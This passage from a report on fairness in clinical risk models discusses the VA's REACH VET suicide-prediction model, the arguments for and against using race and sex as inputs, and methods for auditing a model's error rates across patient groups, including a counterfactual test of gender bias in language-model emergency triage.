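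The findings for Black patients conflict. Coley's suicide models missed nearly all Black patients who died by suicide, and the Birmingham crisis model ranked Black patients less accurately. The adolescent model and the Kaiser audit found no clear disparity. Differences in the predicted outcome probably explain some of this conflict, since suicide attempts provide many more cases than deaths. Coley's results do not show that every suicide model fails Black patients, nor does the Kaiser audit show that models of attempts are safe.

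Tested models have both missed Black patients and wrongly flagged them. In Coley's data, Black patients at risk of suicide rarely got a flag that might have led to help. In Toronto, Black patients who posed no danger were more likely to be flagged for aggression, which could lead to restraint. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would reduce the number a suicide model misses, but it would increase the number an aggression model wrongly flags.

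## Should race and sex be inputs? The case of the US veterans' suicide-risk model

Coley's suicide models used race as an input and missed nearly all the Black patients who died. An obvious response is to leave race out, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did with its own suicide model in 2025. Journalists had reported a year earlier that the VA's model favoured White men.

The VA's programme is called REACH VET, short for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment. It has run nationally since 2017 and has flagged more than 130,000 veterans.

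### How the VA built the model

VA researchers published a first version with 381 variables in 2015. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) then looked for a shorter one. They used the records of all 6,360 VA patients who died by suicide in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, and a 1% sample of patients who were alive at the same dates. Their method was penalised logistic regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

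prediction error + penalty × total size of the weights.

A predictor therefore keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. A model with 61 predictors identified about as many of the suicides as the one with 381. More complex algorithms did only slightly better, so the VA adopted the 61-predictor model.

A presentation by the Veterans Health Administration (2017), the VA's health service, lists every weight. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a weight gives the number by which that fact multiplies a patient's odds of suicide, if everything else in the record stays the same. The presentation abbreviates the predictors' names, but the meaning of these is fairly clear:

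| Fact in the record | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.584 | 1.79 |
| Not White | −0.118 | 0.89 |
| Male | 0.456 | 1.58 |
| Suicide attempt in the past six months | 0.462 | 1.59 |
| Discharge from psychiatric care in the past month | 0.608 | 1.84 |
| Homeless in the past two years | −0.120 | 0.89 |

A White patient's predicted odds were thus twice those of a non-White patient with the same history, and a White man's were 3.2 times those of a non-White woman. Patients with no recorded race were presumably the baseline, so their predicted odds would be just over half those of an otherwise identical White patient. In Coley's data, patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate of any group.

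A variable's weight does not show whether a group scores high or low overall. The weight for homelessness, taken alone, lowers a patient's score. But the same presentation reports that flagged patients used homelessness services more than the average patient did, because homeless veterans often have other facts in their records that raise the score.

### What follows a flag, and whether it helps

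Each month the model scores everyone who has used VA care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each medical centre. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined seven centres for *Veteran Suicide* (2022) and found that each had between 16 and 46 names on its list for June 2021. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and considers changes such as a safety plan for crises. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that by September 2021 staff had tried to contact 99% of flagged patients, and that 89% of the attempts succeeded.

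The model does find people whom clinicians had overlooked. According to the 2017 presentation, clinicians had identified only 30% of the patients in the model's top 0.1% as high-risk.

The programme's benefit is hard to measure because the model flags patients when their records look worst, and many would have improved anyway. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, measured how flagged patients changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it, and subtracted the change in patients just below the threshold. They then subtracted the difference calculated the same way for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

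By this measure, the programme reduced the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt by about 5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex, and by 2 points without adjustment. Patients also had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients, and more of them received a new safety plan. The groups' trends already differed slightly before the flag, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

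The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and estimated that the suicide rate was 0.92 times what it would have been without the programme (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). They calculate that detecting a 10% reduction over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so a modest benefit remains possible.

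Part of the difficulty is that the model flags few of the patients who die by suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, applied it to all VA patients in five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the following 30 days. Only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 patients the model had flagged, so it missed 98.1% of the deaths. The list had 35 times as many places as there were deaths, so a shortage of places does not explain the misses. The model was better at identifying patients who would either attempt suicide or die by it, but still missed 85.5% of them.

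Ronald Kessler, who led the 2017 work, told Government Executive that a different model, applied only to recently hospitalized patients, could reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide with the same effort (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

No version of the model can rank veterans who do not use VA care. FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the suicide rate has fallen among veterans enrolled in VA care and risen among those who are not. This difference is encouraging for VA care in general, but it is not evidence that the model works, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

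### The 2024 investigation

The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, reported in 2024 that the model gave preference to White men and to men who were divorced or widowed, but to no group of women. The model left out intimate partner violence and military sexual trauma, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans. Military sexual trauma is the VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during service (Hein, 2024, *Predictors of non‐fatal suicide attempts among Veterans Health Administration*). The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, another publication of the same investigation, adds that the model left out sexual orientation and gender identity, although VA researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

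The terms for divorced and widowed men attracted a lot of attention but had little effect on the score. None of the model's three terms for combinations of facts raises the odds by more than 9%. Another term appears to lower the odds by 18% for people who are married or living with a partner, so a divorced woman would still score higher than an otherwise identical married woman. The weights for being male and for being White were far larger.

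Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, replied that the agency had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. Being a man, and especially a White man, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors that mainly affect women. Divorce and bereavement predicted it only in men. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the model prioritises only the people at highest risk, though "being male does have a positive value" (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). VA officials also pointed to the reduction in suicide attempts among flagged patients.

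The VA is right that the weights reflect real differences in recorded deaths. Male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, and in Coley's data White patients had a much higher recorded rate than Black patients. The investigation emphasized that the suicide rate rose 24% among female veterans between 2020 and 2021, compared with 6% among men, but one year's change from a lower starting point is weak evidence that the model ranked women wrongly.

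Miller's explanation for leaving out sexual trauma is less convincing. Whether a predictor is "powerful" depends on whose deaths the developers are trying to predict. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the VA they experienced military sexual trauma, and women are roughly 9% of VA patients, so about 5% of all patients report it. Even if sexual trauma predicted suicide very well in women, including it would reduce the model's total error only a little, and a penalised regression could easily drop it. Developers would have to test it among women to find out whether it matters for them.

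The training data were also old. They covered deaths in 2009 to 2011, and the VA had not changed the model's weights since 2017, even though the number of women using VA services rose from about 160,000 in 2001 to over 800,000 in 2024.

Neither side published the figures that could have settled the argument. The VA said it had tested the model for fairness across key demographic groups, but it declined to give The Fuller Project data on the patients the model flagged without a formal freedom of information request. GAO had reviewed the programme two years earlier to describe it and its benefits, but did not aim to compare the model's accuracy between groups.

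### Version 2.0 and Congress

In September 2024 Jon Tester, then chair of the Senate veterans committee, introduced a bill that would have required the VA to add "risk factors weighted for women," including military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. The VA was already revising the model, partly in response to a report by the charity Disabled American Veterans, and began using version 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes both factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

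In the funding law for fiscal 2026, signed in November 2025, Congress urged the VA to use predictive modelling to prevent suicide and provided $698 million for suicide prevention as a whole.

Version 2.0 also differs from its predecessor in most other respects. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the paper describing the model, says that the developers combined several algorithms and used records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The model has 650 predictors, some of which describe the area where a patient lives. The summary reports that it identifies more cases than its predecessor and has "equitable performance across demographic groups." It gives no figures by sex or race and does not define "equitable", which could mean similar AUCs, similar sensitivity or good calibration in each group. The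 Northern California results showed that a model can have similar AUCs across groups but quite different sensitivity.

Adding sexual trauma to the model should help women who have disclosed it, but it could harm those who have not. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* mentions anonymous surveys suggesting that more than two in three women veterans have experienced it, twice the share who tell their VA provider. If so, about half of the women with a recorded "no" have also experienced it. The model will score them as lower risk than women who disclosed it, just as a missing diagnosis code lowers a patient's score. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans argued that under-reporting was no reason to ignore the women who do report it. That seems right, as long as staff do not take a recorded "no" as reassurance.

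### With race and without it

The argument for including race is that the same record can imply different risks in different groups. In the earlier two-group example, where clinicians had coded less of the need in group B, including each patient's group as an input would correct the model's scores.

The argument for leaving race out is partly one of principle. If race is left out, two veterans with the same history get the same score, and neither loses a place on the list because of their race. Another argument is statistical and depends on how accurately officials record suicides.

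Suppose that 80% of the patients with a certain clinical history are White and 20% are Black, and that the recorded suicide rate is twice as high for the White patients, similar to the difference that the first REACH VET model assumed between White and non-White patients. These are the rates per 10,000 patients:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded suicides | 20 | 10 |
| Predicted by a model with race | 20 | 10 |
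| Predicted by a model without race | 18 | 18 |
| True suicides, if the records are complete | 20 | 10 |
| True suicides, if officials record only half of Black patients' suicides | 20 | 20 |

If the records are complete, the model with race is correct. The model without race overestimates Black patients' risk by 80%, so using it would give some of them places that would otherwise go to White patients at greater risk. But if half of the suicides among Black patients are missing from the records, the model without race is nearly correct for everyone, and the model with race estimates Black patients' risk at half its true level. In both cases, the model with race would score better in an audit that used the recorded deaths.

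Half is probably too high, because undetermined deaths could explain only a small part of the gap between White and Black suicide rates in Rockett and colleagues' figures.

Race is most useful as an input when the other inputs have gaps and the label is accurate. If the label undercounts a group, a model that includes race learns to repeat the undercount. REACH VET probably has both problems, and nobody has measured which is larger.

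Leaving race out does not stop a model from ranking racial groups differently, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. The first version of REACH VET, for example, had no input for involvement with the criminal justice system, but Harris and colleagues found that it flagged 1.5% of the patients in the VA's programmes for veterans who had been arrested or imprisoned, 15 times the overall rate. These patients presumably had more of the diagnoses, suicide attempts and emergency visits that raised the score. In version 2.0, the predictors that describe a patient's area could carry information about race in the same way, since many American neighbourhoods are segregated.

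The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is the best-known proof that a model can be unfair to Black patients without using race. Researchers have similar worries about the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which predicts hospital admission or death within a year. *Racial Bias in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans*, a description of a research project, notes that the score does not routinely use race but may still misjudge Black veterans' risk, because it also leaves out the social conditions that affect their health. The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes an investigation of the score using data on 4.3 million veterans. The project proposed to test several remedies, including adding information about social conditions.

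Direct comparisons of the same suicide model with and without race would be more useful than this evidence, but they are scarce. The closest is Jeanselme and colleagues' test of using ethnicity to fill in missing laboratory results, which changed Black patients' priority far more than it changed the overall AUC. Removing race from a model's inputs could likewise change which patients are prioritized while barely changing overall accuracy. Comparing the two versions of REACH VET would not isolate the effect of race, because the VA also changed the training data, the algorithm and most of the predictors when it removed race. VA researchers could isolate it by retraining version 2.0 with race added and seeing which patients move on or off the list.

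The case for keeping sex as an input is stronger. VA researchers have found that men and women have different risk factors for suicide, and a model that includes sex can weight a factor differently for women. The first version made poor use of this information, mainly using it to raise men's scores. Without it, the model would tend to overestimate women's risk of dying by suicide and underestimate men's.

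Yet the risk of dying may not be the best basis for ranking. Dent and colleagues suggest that REACH VET may prevent attempts but not deaths because it works less well for some patients, such as men or people who use more lethal methods. If so, some women who narrowly miss the list might benefit more from a call than some men on it, but nobody has tested this. The outcome a model is trained to predict can also affect fairness directly. In *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026), a model trained only on firearm suicides was fairer by sex and race than one trained on all suicides.

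### Why a group's share of the flags is not enough

According to McCarthy and colleagues, women were 7% of the patients whom REACH VET flagged in 2017 and 2018, slightly below their roughly 9% share of VA patients. Whether they are under-represented on the list depends on their share of suicides. If women account for 4% of suicides, they are over-represented, and if they account for 12%, they are badly under-represented. Knowing that share would still not be enough to judge the model, because it could flag the right number of women but choose the wrong ones.

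Harris and colleagues' results for patients in the VA's criminal justice programmes show how misleading a share can be. Here the outcome is a suicide attempt or death within 30 days:

| | All VA patients | Patients in the justice programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 100% | 0.8% |
| Share of flagged patients | 100% | 11.8% |
| Attempts and deaths per 100,000 patients | 36 | 362 |
| Positive predictive value | 5.2% | 6.8% |
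| False negative rate | 85.5% | 71.9% |

Flags for veterans with a criminal record were right slightly more often than flags in general, so the first two rows alone don't show that the model was biased against these patients. Nor is there good reason to conclude that it served them especially well, since it missed nearly three quarters of those who attempted suicide or died.

Judging whether REACH VET is fair to women or Black veterans would require the VA to publish the figures in the last two rows separately for each group, along with calibration near the threshold. Sensitivity matters most here, because a flag leads to a review and an offer of help.

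Suicides are too rare for the VA to compare groups precisely. Even if women accounted for one in ten of the 179 suicides a month, a model that flags 2% of the people who die by suicide would flag about four of those women a year nationwide. Attempts are more than ten times as common, so the VA could compare groups on attempts much sooner if its staff record them equally well for everyone.

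## How is a model audited for unequal performance?

An audit compares a model's errors between groups of patients. It needs the scores that staff saw, the outcomes that followed and the patients' recorded characteristics, which most large services already hold. The arithmetic is simple. It is harder to decide what to compare and to know when a difference is larger than chance. A service could work through these steps:

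1. State the decision and the threshold, including who sees the score, what they do about a flag and how many patients they have time for. If each team gets its 25 highest-scoring patients, as in Birmingham, the score needed for a flag varies between teams and from one list to the next. The auditor should then reconstruct the lists that staff received instead of applying one cut-off to everyone.
2. Choose the groups before looking at any results. Keep patients with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group, since Coley's suicide models missed most of the deaths among such patients.
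3. Compare how complete the records are in each group. Useful measures include the share of patients with no contact in the past six months, with no questionnaire score and with no notes.
4. Calculate sensitivity, the false positive rate and positive predictive value for each group at the working threshold, with confidence intervals. Check calibration too, especially for scores near the threshold.
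5. Do the same for intersectional groups that have enough cases.
6. Check the label against an independent standard, such as a diagnostic interview, in a random sample that includes patients with low scores. If the label is wrong more often in one group, the figures from step 4 will be wrong too.
7. Repeat the audit once the model is in use, and again whenever staff change how they record information.

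Auditors usually compare groups by race and sex, partly because the law forbids discrimination based on them. Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom, in *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, a tutorial for the fairness software Fairlearn, point out that class, language, citizenship and rural residence also affect health but often lack this protection, so researchers know much less about how errors differ across these groups. A mental health service should probably also compare patients by language and housing. In Bradford, hardly any of the women who did not use English had a code for depression screening, and in Toronto, patients without stable housing got more false alarms.

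### Why no model can meet every criterion

Suppose a group has N patients and a share p of them have the outcome. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N patients without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

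*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of a tool that predicts reoffending, shows that if the prevalence p differs between two groups and the predictive value is the same, the groups cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The only exceptions are models that flag nobody wrongly or identify no true cases.

In the first two columns of this table, the model has a predictive value of 50% and a sensitivity of 60%. The third column shows what happens if the service insists on equalised odds instead:

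| | Outcome rate 20% | Outcome rate 10%, same predictive value | Outcome rate 10%, same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 | 135 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% | 15% |

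When predictive values are equal, patients without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the group where the outcome is more common. That looks unfair to them, but in the third column the rates of wrong flags are equal only because another 75 people in the other group are wrongly flagged, which helps nobody.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) discusses another criterion, whether the number of flags in each group matches the number of people with the outcome. The model in the first two columns treats both groups alike by this standard, with 1.2 flags for each patient who has the outcome. The third column has almost two flags for each such patient.

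### Letting the decision choose the measure

Since the criteria conflict, the auditor has to decide in advance which one matters most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, propose choosing it based on who reads the score, what they do next, and the harm each kind of error causes. A flag for likely hospital readmission leads to home visits and earlier follow-up, so they would compare the share of cases missed in each patient group. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate.

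Outreach lists in mental health are also limited in length, so it makes sense to compare the model's sensitivity across patient groups at the list's actual length. If a flag can lead to restraint, the audit should compare false positive rates first.

However, false positive rates are easy to misread. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a group's rate depends on how risk is spread within the group, and less accurate predictions can lower it. The rate can also fall because more low-risk people enter the group. Suppose a psychiatric ward has 100 Black patients who never become aggressive, and the model wrongly flags 20 of them. If the hospital then detains another 100 calm Black patients and the model flags none, the false positive rate drops from 20% to 10%. The audit results would look better, although the 20 wrongly flagged patients are no better off and the hospital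 may have detained 100 people unnecessarily.

### Small numbers

Suppose 30 patients in a group have the outcome and the model flags 15 of them. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

observed sensitivity ± 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of cases]

This gives 50% plus or minus 18 percentage points, or roughly 32% to 68%, so the model might find two thirds of the people who need help or only one third. With 100 cases the interval would be 40% to 60%, and with 400 it would be 45% to 55%.

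Sensitivity is measured only among patients who had the outcome, so a group can have thousands of patients and still be too small to audit. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 50% and 60% needs about 385 cases in each group. In Birmingham, where a crisis followed about 4% of scores, that would take nearly 10,000 scores per group. It would take more in practice, because many scores belong to the same people.

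Few audits of small groups come close to this. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two algorithms work in many groups of patients. It could calculate a required size for 156 of these groups, and only 57 were large enough. The formula above also becomes less reliable in tiny groups. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time in groups of 200 but only 91.4% in groups of 10.

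Another way to separate real gaps from chance is bootstrapping, which *One Size Fits None* (2025) applies to predictions of death. A computer draws patients at random from the test data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between two groups. It does this 1,000 times. If the same group comes out ahead in more than 95% of the draws, the researchers treat the gap as real. Bootstrapping avoids some of the formula's assumptions but adds no patients, and the intervals for the smaller groups were still wide. No statistical method could make the Massachusetts comparison reliable, because it relied on one Black patient who had attempted suicide.

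Testing many groups can turn up gaps that aren't real. If a model has no real gaps and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Roy and colleagues use a standard correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false.

Whether a model passes an audit for a small group can also depend on the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes that it is unfair. Suppose the service wants a sensitivity of at least 60% in every group. For the group with 30 cases, the paper's one-sided version of the formula gives limits of 35% and 65%. The optimist passes the model because its sensitivity could be above 60%, while the pessimist fails it because its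 sensitivity could be well below that. In very small groups, almost any model will pass the optimist's test and fail the pessimist's.

Neither verdict is much use to a service with 30 cases. It would do better to report that it has too few cases to tell whether the model performs unequally, and then pool data across several years or with other trusts. Otherwise readers may take the lack of a significant gap as reassurance. Roy and colleagues note that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because the auditor tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in all three situations.

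### Looking at race and gender together

Dividing patients by two characteristics at once makes the groups even smaller, but it can reveal errors that separate comparisons hide by averaging. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) describes free software for this. The software's first component calculates error rates for each combined group and can leave out groups below a chosen size. The other two components test whether the gaps between groups are larger than chance would produce, one for models of patients who may have received a treatment that affects the outcome and the other for models that don't involve a treatment.

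They tried it on a model that predicts which people with glaucoma, an eye disease, will need surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data came from All of Us, a large American research programme:

| Group in the test data | Patients | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 69% | 40% |
| White | 485 | 61% | 30% |
| Women | 433 | 72% | 33% |
| Men | 402 | 56% | 34% |
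| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |

The model's sensitivity was 56% for all men, but 72% for Black men and 45% for White men. An auditor who checked only minority groups would have overlooked White men, the group the model missed most often.

Souligne and Subbian emphasise that the largest gap in sensitivity was 33 percentage points between combined race and gender groups, compared with 8 by race and 17 by gender. But subdividing groups can never shrink the largest gap, because a larger group's sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities of its parts. The gap will grow unless the parts are identical, so it is more useful to test whether it is bigger than chance would make it.

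The software's third component tests whether performance gaps between groups could be due to chance. It shuffles the group labels among patients many times and compares the real gaps with those from the shuffled data. The resulting "unfairness value" is near zero if random labels produce gaps about as large as the real ones. The values for the glaucoma model approached zero.

A value near zero doesn't show that the model is fair. Souligne and Subbian warn that the value also tends towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome. The test also takes the other information in the record as given. If a model misses Black patients because clinicians gave them fewer diagnoses, comparing patients with the same diagnoses may show no gap even though the model still misses Black patients.

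In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) then applied the toolkit to two published models. One predicts bleeding in people who take SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Its false positive rates were similar across groups, but its sensitivity varied a good deal, and some unfairness values exceeded the researchers' limit. However, the groups' confidence intervals overlapped substantially. Only 667 of the 12,850 participants had a bleed. At that rate, about ten of the 183 Asian participants would have had one, which is too few to compare Asian women with Asian men.

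### Explaining a gap

When an auditor finds a real gap, its cause affects what the service should do. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. One group may include more patients who are hard to rank. The paper suggests stating assumptions about causes explicitly and weighting patients to make groups more comparable.

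For example, weighting patients by how long they had gone without contact could test whether sparse records explain the Birmingham model's lower AUC for Black patients. If so, the trust could contact people it had lost touch with. The paper also warns that when some people are absent from the data for reasons that differ between groups, the simple comparison and some of the more sophisticated tests may be invalid without assumptions about why those people are absent. Mental health trusts always face this problem, because their records exclude people who were never referred.

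Automatic explanations need particular caution. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that changes the features suspected of standing in for group membership and measures how the scores change. On synthetic data, where they knew the cause of every gap, it was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong features to test, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and gave no warning. Similarly, an auditor who tests only postcodes could wrongly clear a model that relies on the number of past appointments.

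### When race is missing or arrives late

An auditor can only put patients in the right group if someone has recorded which group they belong to. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied how long it takes for race and ethnicity to be recorded, using data from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. Among the 5.3 million adults whose race or ethnicity eventually appeared in the data, it arrived late for 73% and at least 60 days late for over half. Part of this delay came from sending data to the central registry, but an outside auditor would face that delay too.

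The researchers then reconstructed what an analyst would have seen immediately after the first quarter of 2018, when race was available for only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in that analysis. They compared the early figures with those for the same patients once everyone's race was known. The table shows how many percentage points too low the early figures were:

| | American Indian and Alaska Native | Asian and Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic | White |
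|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a depression diagnosis | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Share screened for depression | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.87 | −0.18 | 1.38 |

The early figures were nearly all too low because patients whose race data arrived late tended to be older and sicker. More importantly for an audit, the errors were unequal, and they shifted the measured difference in depression screening between White and Hispanic patients by about 1.6 points. Errors of this size are tolerable in national figures, but at individual practices, 13% of the estimates across all the conditions and tests in the study were wrong by more than 10 points. A single mental health service auditing its own model is in a position more like that of an individual practice.

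In Lambeth, by contrast, patients with no recorded ethnicity had fewer mental health diagnoses than other patients. The two findings probably concern different groups. Gosciak and colleagues excluded the roughly 11% of patients whose race was never recorded, and these patients may be more like those in Lambeth with no recorded ethnicity.

Auditors sometimes estimate missing race from a patient's first name, surname and address. The method that Gosciak and colleagues tested gives each patient a probability of belonging to each group, so a patient with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black patient. It identified Hispanic patients well (AUC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (AUC 0.68). It made the estimates for individual groups somewhat more accurate, but it significantly reduced the errors in differences between groups for only three of the six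 outcomes, which did not include depression diagnoses or depression screening.

Wrong guesses about patients' race tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 40% for Black patients and 60% for White patients, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong in the other. The audit would measure sensitivities of 44% and 56%, so a 20-point gap would look like 12 points. Imputed race can supplement an audit, but it can't replace asking patients. The service should also rerun each audit on the same patients about a year later, when more of them have a recorded ethnicity.

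The American study measured differences in diagnosis and testing, not errors in a predictive model. Delayed data could distort an audit of a model's sensitivity more, because so few patients have the outcome.

### Changing only the patient's stated sex

In a counterfactual test, the auditor gives the model the same case twice, changing only a characteristic such as sex or race, and checks whether the answer changes. This avoids comparing different patients. The eating disorder experiment described earlier used this test with invented cases.

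In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used details from real emergency visits to a Boston hospital to write short patient summaries. Each summary gave the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medicines, plus an invented first name. For 9,346 summaries, they made a second version that changed the gender and replaced the name with one typical of the same racial group. Five language models then rated the urgency of each version from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

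The researchers also ran a version of the test that removed name, age and gender from both summaries:

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Pairs with different ratings after removing name, age and gender | Times the woman was rated less urgent for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
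| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender beyond random variation. The third column of the table makes this doubtful for at least three of them. With name, age and gender removed, the two summaries in a pair should be identical, so different ratings probably mean that the model is inconsistent. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron gave different ratings to these pairs about as often as they did when gender changed, or more often. The researchers measured this inconsistency directly only for Gemini, by submitting the same summaries twice, and found 2 changes in 499. An auditor should repeat that check for every model.

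The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random inconsistency should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 4%. For chest pain, the ratio was 9 to 1. Young and Matthews had expected psychiatric cases to be among the worst too, but the ratios were only 1.45 to 1 for DeepSeek and 1.20 to 1 for Gemini.

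A calibration check would not have caught DeepSeek's bias. At each level of urgency, the hospital had admitted almost the same share of women as of men, and the largest difference was 1.3 percentage points. The bias changed the balance in only a few per cent of cases, too few to move these averages much.

The test did not change patients' race, so it cannot show whether the models treat a Black patient differently from an otherwise identical White one. The researchers plan to test this next. Their patient summaries also left out much that a triage nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks and behaves, which matters a great deal in psychiatric emergencies. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures have little bearing on newer models.

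More basically, a counterfactual test cannot show which answer is right, as in the eating disorder experiment. It also leaves the rest of the record unchanged, where most of the problems in mental health models arise. Changing "female" to "male" does not add a diagnosis that a GP never made. In Cincinnati, replacing names and pronouns did not narrow the gap in missed anxiety between girls and boys. A model could give the same answer for both records in every pair and still miss far more women than men. Conversely, a suicide model that uses sex as an input will usually fail the test, even if using sex makes its scores more accurate for both sexes.

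### After the model goes live

Patients, staff and recording habits change, so a model that passes its first audit may fail a later one. A common monitoring method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a measure strays from its expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Roy and colleagues used it to track gaps in error rates between groups on synthetic data. Its false alarms and missed changes depended far more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. They conclude that an alarm limit tuned on one set of patients will not transfer reliably to another. A trust would therefore have to set the limit on its own data, and even then should treat an alarm as a reason to do a full audit.

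### Reporting standards and current practice

Researchers have agreed on standards for reporting and judging prediction models, but these leave most of an audit's design to the auditor. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* asks developers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and to discuss fairness when they interpret their results. Developers could apparently satisfy it by reporting separate AUCs for men and women, which would reveal little about which patients the model misses at the threshold used in practice.

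*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging a finished study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. A poor rating in any one of these areas gives the study a poor rating overall, according to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool. The questions about data and outcomes could expose a badly chosen label. But *Machine Learning and Public Health* criticises both standards for giving only high-level advice on subgroups and no specific fairness measures. It also finds that general toolkits such as Fairlearn and Aequitas do not support calibration for particular subgroups.

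Researchers outside psychiatry have rarely done this kind of audit, even in prominent studies. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, such as equal opportunity or equalised odds, though some compared AUCs by sex or race. The team had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because they came after fairness metrics were well known.

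Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and unclear guidance about which metrics to use. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, one racial or ethnic group made up more than half of the study population. They searched for papers in November 2023, before the current versions of the two standards came out, so practice may have improved since.

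## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

When an audit finds that a model misses more people in one group than in another, developers can change the training data, the training method or the model's scores. Tests in mental health show that each approach can narrow a measured gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But overall accuracy can stay the same while one group's results get much worse.

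### Before training: reweighting

Reweighting makes some patients' records count for more than others during training. The usual formula gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

(group's share of all patients × outcome's share of all patients) ÷ share of all patients with both.

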